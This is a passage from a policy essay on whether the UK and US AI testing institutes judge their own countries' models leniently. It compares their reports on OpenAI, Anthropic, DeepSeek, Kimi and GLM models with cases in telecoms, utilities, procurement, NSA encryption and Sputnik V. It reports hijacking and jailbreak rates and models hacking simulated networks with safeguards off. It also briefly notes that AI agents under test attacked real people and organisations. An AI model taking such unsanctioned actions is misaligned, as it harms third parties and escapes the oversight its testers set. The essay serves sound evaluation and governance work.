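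The findings were awkward for both companies and for the American government, which had awarded them defence contracts that summer. They are good evidence that the institutes looked hard for faults in their partners' products. However, the public learned of the faults from the companies, and AISI and CAISI (2025) referred readers to the two blog posts for details. Even AISI's opinion that OpenAI's protections had become substantially stronger reached the public through OpenAI.

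Keeping a flaw secret makes sense until the company has fixed it, but that does not explain why the company should write the public account of it. After OpenAI fixed ChatGPT Agent, CAISI could have published its own report with the success rate and a list of what remained unfixed.

### Hacking tests of Claude and GPT

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has published its hacking tests of American models under its own name. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed 73% of its expert-level tasks, which no model could do before April 2025. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, tested a month later, finished a 32-step simulated network in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, an industrial simulation which the earlier version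 had failed to finish, in three of ten attempts.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored almost the same as the first version of Mythos on expert tasks, with 71.4% against 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The lower figure for Mythos may mean that AISI had changed the set of tasks. GPT-5.5 finished the simulated network in two of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to rank the companies, since three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The results show no sign that AISI favours either developer.

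The most alarming result came on 1 December, in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security than the earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, which implies a true success rate of at least about 74% under the same conditions. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The quickest successful run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

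The test had important limits. AISI ran it with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on. AISI expects to test other companies' models on Zero Energy later, so nobody can yet tell whether OpenAI is ahead. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the British government's cyber security centre still thought the result serious enough to urge organisations to reassess their resilience.

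*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, reaches a milder conclusion: the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. It scored 52% at evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Zero Energy had no defenders, so AISI did not test evasion, the skill in which Irregular found almost no improvement. The two testers may also mean different things by "hardened". The government institute published the more alarming result about an American supplier, which a lenient tester would not be expected to do.

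### DeepSeek in September 2025

CAISI published its first large report on a Chinese developer on 30 September 2025, five days after referring readers to OpenAI's and Anthropic's blog posts. It tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), some of which it built privately.

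The best American model solved over 20% more of the hacking and software tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In a simulated workplace, agents built on R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's hidden instructions as agents built on American frontier models. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

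Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the announcement to promote American products. "American AI dominates," he said, and relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". American AI is also foreign in countries such as Singapore and Ireland. Lutnick's comments do not make the measurements wrong, but they clearly show which result his department welcomed. The AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results. CAISI must also assess American systems, but it describes the instruction to publish as applying only to Chinese ones.

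The headline finding that DeepSeek lagged behind American models depends on which American models it is compared with. CAISI later published a table of eight benchmarks that includes gpt-oss, an American model that, like DeepSeek's, anyone can download and run. DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight and lost only on the two hacking tests. A ministry choosing between the two to run on its own computers would therefore have found the Chinese model stronger on most of these tests, though the security findings might still have ruled it out.

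The claim about price has a similar weakness. CAISI said that one American model cost 35% less than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5 mini, a small version of OpenAI's leading model. The comparison is fair for a buyer who wants DeepSeek's level of performance at the lowest price, but it does not support the claim in CAISI's opening paragraph that DeepSeek's models lag behind American ones on cost.

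The jailbreak figures may come from two kinds of product. In a later report, CAISI said that it downloads Chinese models and runs them on its own servers, but uses American models through cloud services, with the developers' filters on when it tests safeguards. If it did the same in September 2025, the 94% is for a model without filters and the 8% is for a model with them. That comparison is reasonable for a state worried about criminals, who can run DeepSeek without any filter, but less useful to a bank choosing between two hosted services.

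The hijacking figure also depends on which attacks CAISI tried. In a later post, CAISI stressed that such tests must keep changing to stay useful. Other attacks could make DeepSeek's models look better and the American models look worse.

### Later reports on Chinese models

In December 2025 CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. It said Kimi was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind leading American models, and called it a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. However, Kimi scored 50.5% to DeepSeek's 36.7% on one hacking benchmark, while the two tied at 40% on the other. Kimi also beat GPT-5 on a mathematics test, by 93.1% to 91.8%. CAISI included this result in its table but left it out of its key findings. It was more careful about censorship, reporting that Kimi agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when questioned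 in Chinese but only 7% in English.

CAISI described its methods more fully in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 1 May 2026. CAISI (2026) had committed itself to the set of benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. It estimated each model's overall ability with a formula from educational testing:

P(model i solves task j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

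Here θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. CAISI then converted ability to a scale on which every 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would therefore have about a 93% chance.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's results put it level with models only two months old. The results differ mainly because CAISI and DeepSeek used different tests. DeepSeek V4 matched or beat Opus 4.6 on four of CAISI's nine benchmarks, three of them in mathematics. It scored 14 points lower than Opus 4.6 on hacking, 16 lower on a software test called PortBench and 17 lower on abstract reasoning.

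CAISI weighted five subjects equally. Hacking and abstract reasoning had one benchmark each, so DeepSeek's results on these two tests counted for two-fifths of the total, while the three mathematics tests together counted for one-fifth. The hacking score was an estimate from part of the benchmark. Equal weighting is sensible, but dividing the tests into different subjects would have produced a different lag.

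CAISI created PortBench and has not published its tasks. DeepSeek's better scores on public tests may partly reflect training on the answers, which a private test prevents. But CAISI's staff could also have designed PortBench around tasks that American models do well, even unintentionally. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without seeing the tasks.

In the same report, DeepSeek V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. The Commerce Department would have left this finding out if it had wanted only good news for American exporters.

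CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), about a model from another Chinese company, is more favourable still. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable downloadable model at its release and found that no publicly known hijacking attack worked on it. To give the model a fair chance in mathematics, the testers used instructions supplied by its developer. Its scores were 5–10% lower without them. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved writing software exploits, and it answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models did.

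AISI and CAISI's joint report of July 2026 on another Moonshot model, Kimi K3, opens with the finding that the model performed "significantly below" the best hackers. On ExploitBench, a test based on flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi scored 32% but never gained full control of a target in 41 tasks. The best American models gained full control in 20 of the tasks on average, according to NIST. In a 32-step attack on a simulated network, Kimi reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts.

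By that measure Kimi K3 had caught up with Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps in AISI's April test, second to Mythos. The joint report states that Kimi can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, the same conclusion AISI drew about Mythos. But an official who read only the opening lines would probably feel reassured. A tester who calls a rival's model weak criticises the model's quality but also plays down its danger.

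### Whether other testers get the same results

The closest thing to a check on CAISI's work is AISI's separate testing of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, as CAISI had found with different tests. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 performed like the older Opus 4.5, so AISI put it four to seven months behind the best closed models.

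AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model released five months earlier on the short tasks but did worse than one released seven months earlier on the network. CAISI's estimate of eight months covers mathematics and science as well as hacking, so it is not directly comparable with AISI's results, but those results give no sign that CAISI greatly exaggerated the gap. AISI added that it had probably underestimated the downloadable models slightly, because it had not tried any special methods to draw out their ability.

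AISI's price comparison was much more favorable to DeepSeek than CAISI's had been in 2025. One full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI used a newer DeepSeek model and a much more expensive American model than CAISI had, so both institutes could be right. Whether Chinese models look cheap in these comparisons depends partly on which American model the testers choose.

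This agreement suggests that CAISI is competent, but it is weaker evidence that CAISI is impartial, because the British government also buys from American developers and the institutes work closely together. Nobody else appears to have repeated CAISI's full set of DeepSeek tests. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the public ones, but not PortBench or the hijacking test, which CAISI keeps private.

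So far the main published challenge to CAISI's figures comes from the Chinese developers. Z.ai said that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. On CAISI's private PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% to Opus 4.8's 60.7%. It also scored lower on a public test of real software repairs, with 75.3% to Opus 4.8's 87.1%. CAISI's criticism of GLM-5.2 therefore rests partly on tasks that outsiders can see.

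### Warnings that also sell models

The hacking ability that worries a bank also attracts intelligence agencies and helps the developer sell its model, so AISI's hacking results are weaker evidence against leniency than they seem. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) wrote that AISI's report on Mythos backed up Anthropic's claims about the model's skill.

Developers treat hacking ability as a selling point. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it listed a 100% score on ExploitBench among the model's achievements, next to its results in mathematics. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, cited AISI's test of GPT-5.5 as evidence of "extraordinary performance".

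OpenAI also sells this hacking ability to people who defend networks. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of advanced security requests in testing, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies such as IBM and Cisco can build the programme's models into their own products. These customers can use a report that a model hacks well with its safeguards off much as they would use a product review.

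Governments are customers for the same ability. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that the NSA and CAISI had access to Mythos Preview in spring 2026, but the civilian cyber agency CISA did not. OpenAI was meanwhile offering its competing GPT-5.4-Cyber to federal, state and foreign governments. In Britain, DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) cited AISI's evaluations when describing a project to use frontier models for the government's own cyber defence. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American defence contractor Booz Allen, reports the company's own hacking tests of American and Chinese models and then calls for the United States to achieve "cyber overmatch".

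| Result | Who could benefit | Who could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in ChatGPT Agent and Claude's filters, September 2025 | Customers, once the companies had fixed them, and institutes seeking funds | OpenAI, Anthropic and agencies using their products |
| Mythos completes 73% of expert hacking tasks, April 2026 | Anthropic's sales to security customers, and agencies wanting the model | Anthropic, if governments restrict the model |
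| GPT-6.2 Astra wins 12 of 12 attempts, December 2026 | OpenAI's sales to security customers, and agencies wanting the model | OpenAI, if governments restrict the model |
| DeepSeek 12 times as easy to hijack, September 2025 | American developers and exporters | DeepSeek |
| Kimi K2 Thinking behind GPT-5 on most tests, December 2025 | American developers and exporters | Moonshot |
| DeepSeek V4 eight months behind but often cheaper, May 2026 | American developers on quality, DeepSeek on price | American developers on price, DeepSeek on quality |
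| GLM-5.2 the best downloadable model, July 2026 | Z.ai, and officials who want a tougher policy on China | American exporters |
| Kimi K3 "significantly below" the best hackers, July 2026 | American developers, and Moonshot if it fears restrictions | Moonshot's sales to security customers |

A finding that China lags far behind helps American exporters sell their products, while a finding that it is close behind helps officials who want more money for defence or tighter controls on chips. A reader who assumed that the US government always wanted the same answer would sometimes correct for bias in the wrong direction.

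Tests of safeguards are easier to interpret, because weak filters hurt both the developer and its government customers. Leniency towards partners should therefore be easiest to detect in these tests, but the institutes have published fewer figures on their partners' safeguards than on their hacking ability. OpenAI published the only success rate available for ChatGPT Agent, and none is available from the 2025 tests of Claude's filters. CAISI's published comparisons of safeguards appear in reports about Chinese models, in which the American models do better.

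### What nobody outside can see

All five CAISI reports discussed above, including the joint one on Kimi K3, are about Chinese models. CAISI's mandate to publish on Chinese models is enough to explain the imbalance, and its unpublished evaluations might be just as critical of American ones. Either way, foreign readers see the faults of Chinese models in detail and those of American models mainly when a company chooses to describe them.

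AISI also withholds some results. Its July report on downloadable models mentions that internal tests in 2025 had put them six to ten months behind, a finding it had not published at the time. Gaps in publication can also result from safety measures. AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests after AI agents attacked "real people and organizations", as Muncaster (2026) described them in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. It resumed most testing around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Someone who counted reports without knowing about the pause could wrongly attribute a gap to political pressure.

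Other gaps come from the developers. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before release, and eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that AISI lost the chance to test the model while the company could still change its safeguards before launch. Readers can notice a missing report, but they cannot tell whether an institute cut a paragraph from a draft at a developer's request, because neither institute publishes its drafts or a list of the changes developers have asked for.

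To measure leniency, outsiders would also need to know what a tester with no ties to the developer would have found with the same access. No such tester exists for closed American models, because anyone with that access depends on the developer's permission, which is itself a tie. The published figures would therefore look much the same whether AISI's results were entirely fair or somewhat lenient.

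### A study that could detect bias

Two institutes with different interests could test the same models and compare their results. Suppose that CAISI and an institute in a country with no large AI company each tested several American and several Chinese models on identical tasks. The useful measure is the difference between their gaps:

D = (H₁ − F₁) − (H₂ − F₂)

H₁ and F₁ are CAISI's average scores for the American and Chinese models, and H₂ and F₂ are the other institute's scores for the same models. If American models are better, both institutes should find that, and the true difference cancels out of D. If CAISI scored the American models at 70% and the Chinese ones at 50%, while the other institute found 66% and 54%, D would be 20 minus 12, or 8 percentage points. That would show that the institutes disagreed, but not which was biased. AISI would be a poor choice for the second institute,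 because any bias it shared with CAISI would also cancel out.

Blind testing could identify the source of the gap in CAISI's results. A neutral organisation would run all the models through one interface and label them with code letters. CAISI would make half its attempts blind and half knowing the models' names. If its gap were 20 points with the names and 12 without, knowing the names would be influencing its work. Experienced testers may recognise a model from its style, so the organisers should ask them to guess each model's identity and check whether the gap depends on their guesses.

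Blinding cannot correct a biased choice of tasks, so each institute should contribute half the tasks and run all of them. If American models did unusually well on the tasks CAISI wrote, readers would also learn something about PortBench. The neutral organisation would record how many hours and tokens the testers used on each model and publish every result on a date fixed in advance, without asking ministers or developers for approval.

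The study would need far more than ten attempts per model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point value of D, it would need about 785 attempts in each of the four groups, or 3,140 in all, assuming success rates near one-half and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Separating blind from named testing would take more. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt costs $85 with an Opus model and $46 with GLM-5.2. At those rates, computing for the 3,140 attempts would cost about $206,000, or 2% of what CAISI was to receive in 2026. Staff time would add to this, but a few governments could easily share the cost.

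Access would be much harder to arrange. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to give unprotected versions of their models to an organisation that neither their government nor AISI controlled, and the White House has already objected to AISI testing such models first. A smaller version could start without anyone's permission, using gpt-oss and the downloadable models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. It could show whether CAISI is too severe on Chinese models, but not whether either institute is lenient on the closed American models that their governments buy.

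## Evidence from other fields where states own or buy from those they judge

Nobody has studied whether AI testers favour firms that their governments own or buy from, but researchers have studied similar questions with telephone companies, public utilities and government contractors. Regulators tended to favour government-owned companies and facilities, while government purchases had mixed effects. Most of the regulators in these studies could set prices or impose fines, whereas AISI and CAISI mostly give advice, so the size of these effects is a poor guide to AI testing.

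### State-owned telephone companies

When European countries opened their telephone markets to competition in the 1990s, a new company could reach most customers only through the old monopoly's network. It paid the monopoly a fee for every minute of calls the network delivered. The national regulator had the final say on the fee, and in many countries the government still owned some or all of the old monopoly.

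Edwards and Waverman (2006), in *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, compared these fees from 1997 to 2003 in the 15 countries then in the European Union. They controlled for changes that affected the whole EU in a given year and for how urban each country was, because networks cost less per customer in cities. They also scored each regulator from 0 to 12 on features that might protect it from the government, such as fixed terms of office, funding from industry fees and a role for parliament in appointments.

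Where the regulator had an average score, a fully state-owned company received about 0.4 eurocents a minute more than a fully private one. The average fee was 1.07 eurocents, so state ownership was worth more than a third of it. A competitor that sent a billion minutes of calls a year would have paid about €4 million extra. In the version of the model that Edwards and Waverman preferred, the state-owned company's advantage in eurocents a minute was:

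Advantage = 2.618 − 0.344 × I

In this formula, I is the regulator's independence score, which averaged 6.45. One more protective feature removed most of the advantage, and a score of about 7.6 removed all of it. The formula works only near the average. At 10.25, the highest score in the data, it implies a penalty of 0.9 eurocents a minute for a state-owned company, which is hard to believe because the whole fee was usually about one eurocent.

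When the company was fully private, the regulator's independence made no measurable difference to the fee, as one would expect if the government's shareholding was causing the bias.

The study has only 101 observations, and its estimates rest largely on comparisons between countries, which differ in many ways besides ownership. Edwards and Waverman tried to correct for this by sorting regulators into low, middle and high groups, but they based the groups on the same independence score, so some of the problem may remain. A simpler method produced a similar estimate of state-owned companies' advantage but a smaller benefit from each protective feature, 0.2 eurocents. An earlier study by Bauer, using one year of data, also found higher fees under state ownership but no benefit from independence. The evidence that ownership biased the fees is therefore stronger than the evidence that formal protections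 corrected the bias. Edwards and Waverman also concede that their score misses informal independence. Britain scored a middling 5.75, though most industry experts considered its regulator the EU's benchmark for independence.

A similar bias could arise in AI testing. Experts disagreed about how to calculate the cost of carrying a call, so a regulator could choose a method that favored the government's company without breaking any rule. AI testers have similar freedom when they choose tasks and token limits. The two institutes also lack some of the protections that Edwards and Waverman counted. Both depend on government budgets and sit inside departments run by politicians, and the Commerce Department replaced its choice of CAISI director within days.

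However, a telephone regulator's decision was binding and sent money directly to a company the government owned. A test report affects a developer's income only indirectly, and neither government has announced a shareholding in the developers whose models its institute mainly tests. If the US government took the 5% stake in OpenAI that it has discussed, the telephone study would become more relevant, although most of the governments in that study owned much larger shares.

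### Fines for public utilities

American environmental law applies to public bodies as well as companies, which allowed Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, to compare how regulators treat the two. They examined records of about 4,100 power plants and hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and of nearly 4,300 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. The public and private facilities in each group did similar work under the same rules. Konisky and Teodoro controlled for differences in size, past enforcement and local incomes.

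| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant or hospital breaks air rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Power plant or hospital becomes a high-priority violator | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Water utility's health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Water utility's monitoring and reporting violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Regulator takes punitive action over an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
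| Regulator imposes a fine over an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Regulator takes formal action over a water violation | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

Some of these differences are small in absolute terms. The 20% rise in high-priority violators is about one percentage point, and the reduction in fines is about five points. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large air polluter, the gap in violations was no longer statistically significant. They argue that the differences in enforcement still matter because their data cover almost every regulated facility, but only the result on fines is statistically significant by the usual standard.

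They offer several explanations for the lighter penalties. A fine on a public hospital takes money from the public that the regulator serves, and a regulator can hardly close a town's only water supplier. Public managers can appeal to politicians, and regulators may think of them as colleagues. The explanation about fines hardly applies to OpenAI or Google, which are private companies. The one about closing a sole supplier applies in part, because a government that has built a model into its intelligence work would struggle to stop using it.

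Regulators recorded more violations at public facilities than at private ones, so they were not simply ignoring violations at public facilities. They were lenient later, when they decided how to respond. Similarly, AISI and CAISI found serious flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products in 2025 but left the companies to publish the details. The similarity doesn't prove anything about the institutes' motives, but it suggests that a state relying on their tests should look for leniency in publication and follow-up as well as in test scores.

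The comparison is loose in other ways. Konisky and Teodoro studied facilities that governments own and run themselves, whereas the US government's tie to OpenAI is mainly commercial. Most of those facilities belonged to local governments, while the regulators were state and federal agencies.

### Companies that sell to the government

Purchases are a closer match, because both governments already buy from AI developers. In *Unraveling the Impact of Distributed Government Authority*, Abdurakhmonov, Yu and Shi (2026) studied how often the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator, chose to examine Pentagon contractors. Fixed-price contracts, under which the company bears any extra cost, were associated with less OSHA oversight, while cost-plus contracts, under which the Pentagon reimburses the company's costs, were associated with more.

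Their explanation is that the Pentagon vets companies extensively before awarding a fixed-price contract, so OSHA worries less that those companies will behave badly. If so, one agency relaxes because another has already checked the supplier. The same could happen at CAISI without anyone asking for leniency. Its staff might examine a model less closely if the Pentagon had spent 18 months vetting it, even though the Pentagon was checking for different dangers.

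Tax enforcement seems to work the other way. In *Targets of Convenience?*, Gillette, Polk and Stinson found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gave more attention to companies with the largest government contracts and to those that depended most on such contracts, even after accounting for a company's size and its opportunities to avoid tax. They suggest that contractors are convenient targets because they cannot risk a quarrel with the government.

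Gillette and colleagues had to measure the IRS's attention indirectly, from what companies wrote about the IRS in their annual reports and from how many uncertain tax claims ended in a settlement. When they ran similar tests for other federal regulators, most of the results pointed in the opposite direction. The IRS may therefore be the exception, and its result does not show that contracts generally make regulators stricter.

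Investors seem to expect large suppliers to receive lighter penalties than smaller ones. In *Defense procurement fraud, penalties, and contractor influence*, Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk (1999) studied share prices after press reports of fraud investigations, indictments and suspensions in military procurement. Prices fell less for the 100 largest defence contractors than for others, even after allowing for company size. Investors may have thought the Pentagon could not easily replace these firms. Share prices reflect what investors expected, which may differ from the penalties that followed.

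A contractor may also have few penalties because it behaves better. *Government Procurement and Corporate Environmental Policies* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2025) found that government contractors released less toxic pollution because they invested more in reducing it and supervised themselves more closely. Even an impartial inspector would find fewer faults at their factories. The records make it hard to tell good behaviour from leniency. GAO's *Defense Contractors* (2020) found that about 40% of the safety and health violation records lacked the company identification numbers needed to match them with federal contracts.

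For AI testing, this means that a state relying on a test report cannot determine from a contract alone which way to correct it. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, which went from valued supplier to supply chain risk in a week, points to the same conclusion. The main difference is that OSHA and the IRS have legal powers to inspect a company, so a contractor in a dispute with OSHA cannot stop the next inspection, whereas the AI institutes need the developer's permission.

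### The random-number generator the NSA shaped

Foreign governments have had reason to regret trusting technical work from NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Encryption depends on random numbers that an eavesdropper cannot guess. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four approved ways of generating them. One, called Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA, the intelligence agency that now also judges how well AI models can hack. The International Organization for Standardization, to which most countries belong, adopted it too.

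Dual_EC_DRBG uses an elliptic curve, a mathematical object on which a computer can easily multiply a point by a whole number but cannot feasibly work out which number someone used. The standard supplied two points on the curve, P and Q. The generator keeps a secret number, s, and repeats two steps:

New secret number: s′ = x(sP)

Random output: x(s′Q), without its first 16 bits

Here x(…) is the horizontal coordinate of a point. The standard did not explain where Q came from. Whoever chose the points could have kept a number d for which P = dQ. That person could take one block of output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits to recover the point s′Q. Multiplying this point by d gives s′P, whose horizontal coordinate is the generator's next secret number. They could then predict all the generator's later output and decrypt messages that relied on it.

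Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, demonstrated this in a short conference talk in August 2007, using only about 32 bytes of output. They did not accuse anyone of keeping d, and outsiders had no way to find out whether anyone had. NIST left the method in the standard. Emails NIST released years later show that one of its cryptographers asked in 2004 where Q came from. A contributor to the draft replied that the NSA had rejected another way of generating Q and had not allowed him to discuss the idea publicly.

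In September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described a programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption. According to the New York Times, internal memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the flaw the Microsoft researchers found. NIST denied that it would deliberately weaken a standard, but within days it advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA, an American security company, $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

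NIST's advisory committee asked seven outside experts, including the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel, to review what had happened. In its July 2014 report, the committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. One of the experts, Ronald Rivest of MIT, thought it highly likely that the NSA had designed Dual_EC_DRBG to leak users' keys to itself. NIST removed the method from the final standard in 2015. In 2016 it published a policy for developing cryptographic standards, in which it promised openness, public comment and decisions based on technical merit.

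This case shows that a respected technical agency can lend its reputation to another agency's interests without sharing them. NIST's staff only had to defer to colleagues with more expertise, even if they knew nothing about a back door. CAISI has a small budget and also draws on specialists from other agencies. The published evidence did not protect users quickly, because NIST took six years to act on the Microsoft demonstration and did so only after a leak.

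Still, Shumow and Ferguson could find the weakness because NIST had published the whole method. Outsiders cannot check the NSA's AI benchmark in this way because it is classified. A flawed encryption standard is also more dangerous than a flawed test report, because it puts a weakness directly into the products that foreign governments buy, whereas a misleading report does harm only if someone acts on it.

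### The vaccine Russia paid for and approved

On 11 August 2020 Russia's health ministry approved Sputnik V, the first COVID-19 vaccine that any country registered for general use. The Gamaleya institute, which developed the vaccine, belonged to the same ministry. Russia's sovereign wealth fund, the Russian Direct Investment Fund, financed the vaccine and sold it abroad.

Gamaleya had tested the vaccine on 76 volunteers by then. They produced antibodies, but the trials had no placebo group and were far too small to show whether the vaccine prevented disease. The large trial began in September. Whatever the regulator's motives, foreign governments could learn almost nothing from its approval about how well the vaccine worked.

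Argentina authorised Sputnik V on 23 December 2020, before the results of the large trial appeared in a scientific journal. Its regulator had received documents from the Russian side, and Argentina at first left out people over 60 for lack of data, so it did not simply copy Moscow's decision. Hungary authorised the vaccine in January 2021, a reasonable choice for a government that could not get enough Western vaccines while thousands of its people were dying. About 70 countries eventually authorised Sputnik V.

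On 26 April 2021 the five directors of Brazil's health regulator, Anvisa, unanimously refused to let Brazilian states import the vaccine. They said they lacked the data to judge its quality, safety and effectiveness, and that the manufacturer's own documents suggested the modified virus inside it might be able to reproduce. Anvisa also said its inspectors had been unable to visit the Gamaleya institute. Gamaleya denied the vaccine contained any virus that could reproduce, and the Russian fund threatened to sue. In June Anvisa allowed limited imports under strict conditions.

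Brazil's decision also involved outside interests. In its annual report for 2020, the US health department said it had worked to persuade Brazil to reject the Russian vaccine. Brazilian officials denied any influence. A relying state that avoids one government's bias may still face pressure from that government's rival.

In February 2021 The Lancet published Logunov and colleagues' interim analysis of the large vaccine trial. Sixteen of the 14,964 people who got the vaccine (about 0.1%) fell ill with COVID-19, compared with 62 of the 4,902 who got a placebo (about 1.3%). The researchers put the vaccine's efficacy at 91.6%. Other scientists pointed out inconsistencies in the numbers and asked for the underlying data. The developers called the inconsistencies typing errors.

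Later studies in countries that used the vaccine also found it effective. In Buenos Aires province, one dose reduced infections among people aged 60 to 79 by about 79% and hospital admissions by about 88%. A national study in Hungary found that two doses reduced infections by about 86%. Both governments had bought the vaccine and would have welcomed these results, but the studies used records from large populations, and their results were reasonably close to the trial's.

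Argentina's gamble therefore turned out well, but this does not justify the August approval, because a regulator that approves a vaccine without knowing whether it works will sometimes be right. The later results also do not show that Anvisa was wrong to ask for data, since it was also worried about manufacturing. In April 2021 Slovakia's regulator said that the doses delivered there did not match those described in The Lancet. Delay had a downside too, because thousands of people were dying each day in Brazil at the time, although the country already had other vaccines.

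A state that relies on AI tests could copy Anvisa by asking for transcripts and methods instead of accepting a headline result. But Anvisa had leverage, because nobody could import the vaccine without its permission. Most states have no such power over a chatbot, and AISI and CAISI do not need foreign approval to publish a report. Countries that used Sputnik V could also count infections for themselves within months. By the time a government has comparable evidence about an AI model, the developer may have replaced that model.

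### The rule in trade law

Governments negotiating over telephone markets wrote a rule to deal with suppliers that judged their own competitors. The reference paper attached to the World Trade Organization's 1997 agreement on basic telecommunications requires the regulator to be "separate from, and not accountable to, any supplier of basic telecommunications services". The regulator's decisions and procedures must also be impartial towards everyone in the market. Most of the 69 governments in the agreement accepted the paper in whole or in part.

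Edwards and Waverman point out that the rule requires the regulator to be independent of the telephone company but does not explicitly separate all the regulator's work from the government's political functions. A government could therefore own the company and still appoint the regulator and set its budget. EU law went further, requiring countries that kept shares to separate control of the company from regulation. Yet the bias in telephone fees appeared in countries covered by both sets of rules, so formal separation from the supplier did not remove the bias.

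Trading partners can enforce parts of the WTO's reference paper on telecommunications. In 2004, in a case brought by the United States, a WTO panel found that Mexico had failed to keep its telephone connection charges in line with costs. The case did not involve the paper's rule on independent regulators. A panel can compare a price with a cost, but it would have much more difficulty showing that a regulator had been biased.

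AISI and CAISI would probably pass the telecommunications test, because neither belongs to a developer or answers to one. They would pass even if their governments bought most of a developer's products or owned half its shares. The test also doesn't cover a developer's ability to withhold its next model from a critical tester. An equivalent rule for AI would have to cover the institute's relationship with its own government and the terms of its access to models.

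It would also be harder to negotiate. Countries accepted the telephone rule as part of a deal to open their markets to each other's companies, which could lose money if a regulator was biased. States that rely on AI tests mostly read the published results for free and have offered little in return, so they have less to bargain with.

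## Safeguards, and how a relying state can check for them

A state that lacks the bargaining power to negotiate a rule on impartial AI testing can still check which safeguards protect the tests it relies on. Eight safeguards would make lenient, harsh or withheld findings less likely or easier to detect. AISI and CAISI have parts of several, mostly those that govern how they run a test, but they have very little protection from their own governments.

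| Safeguard | Distortion it mainly prevents | AISI | CAISI |
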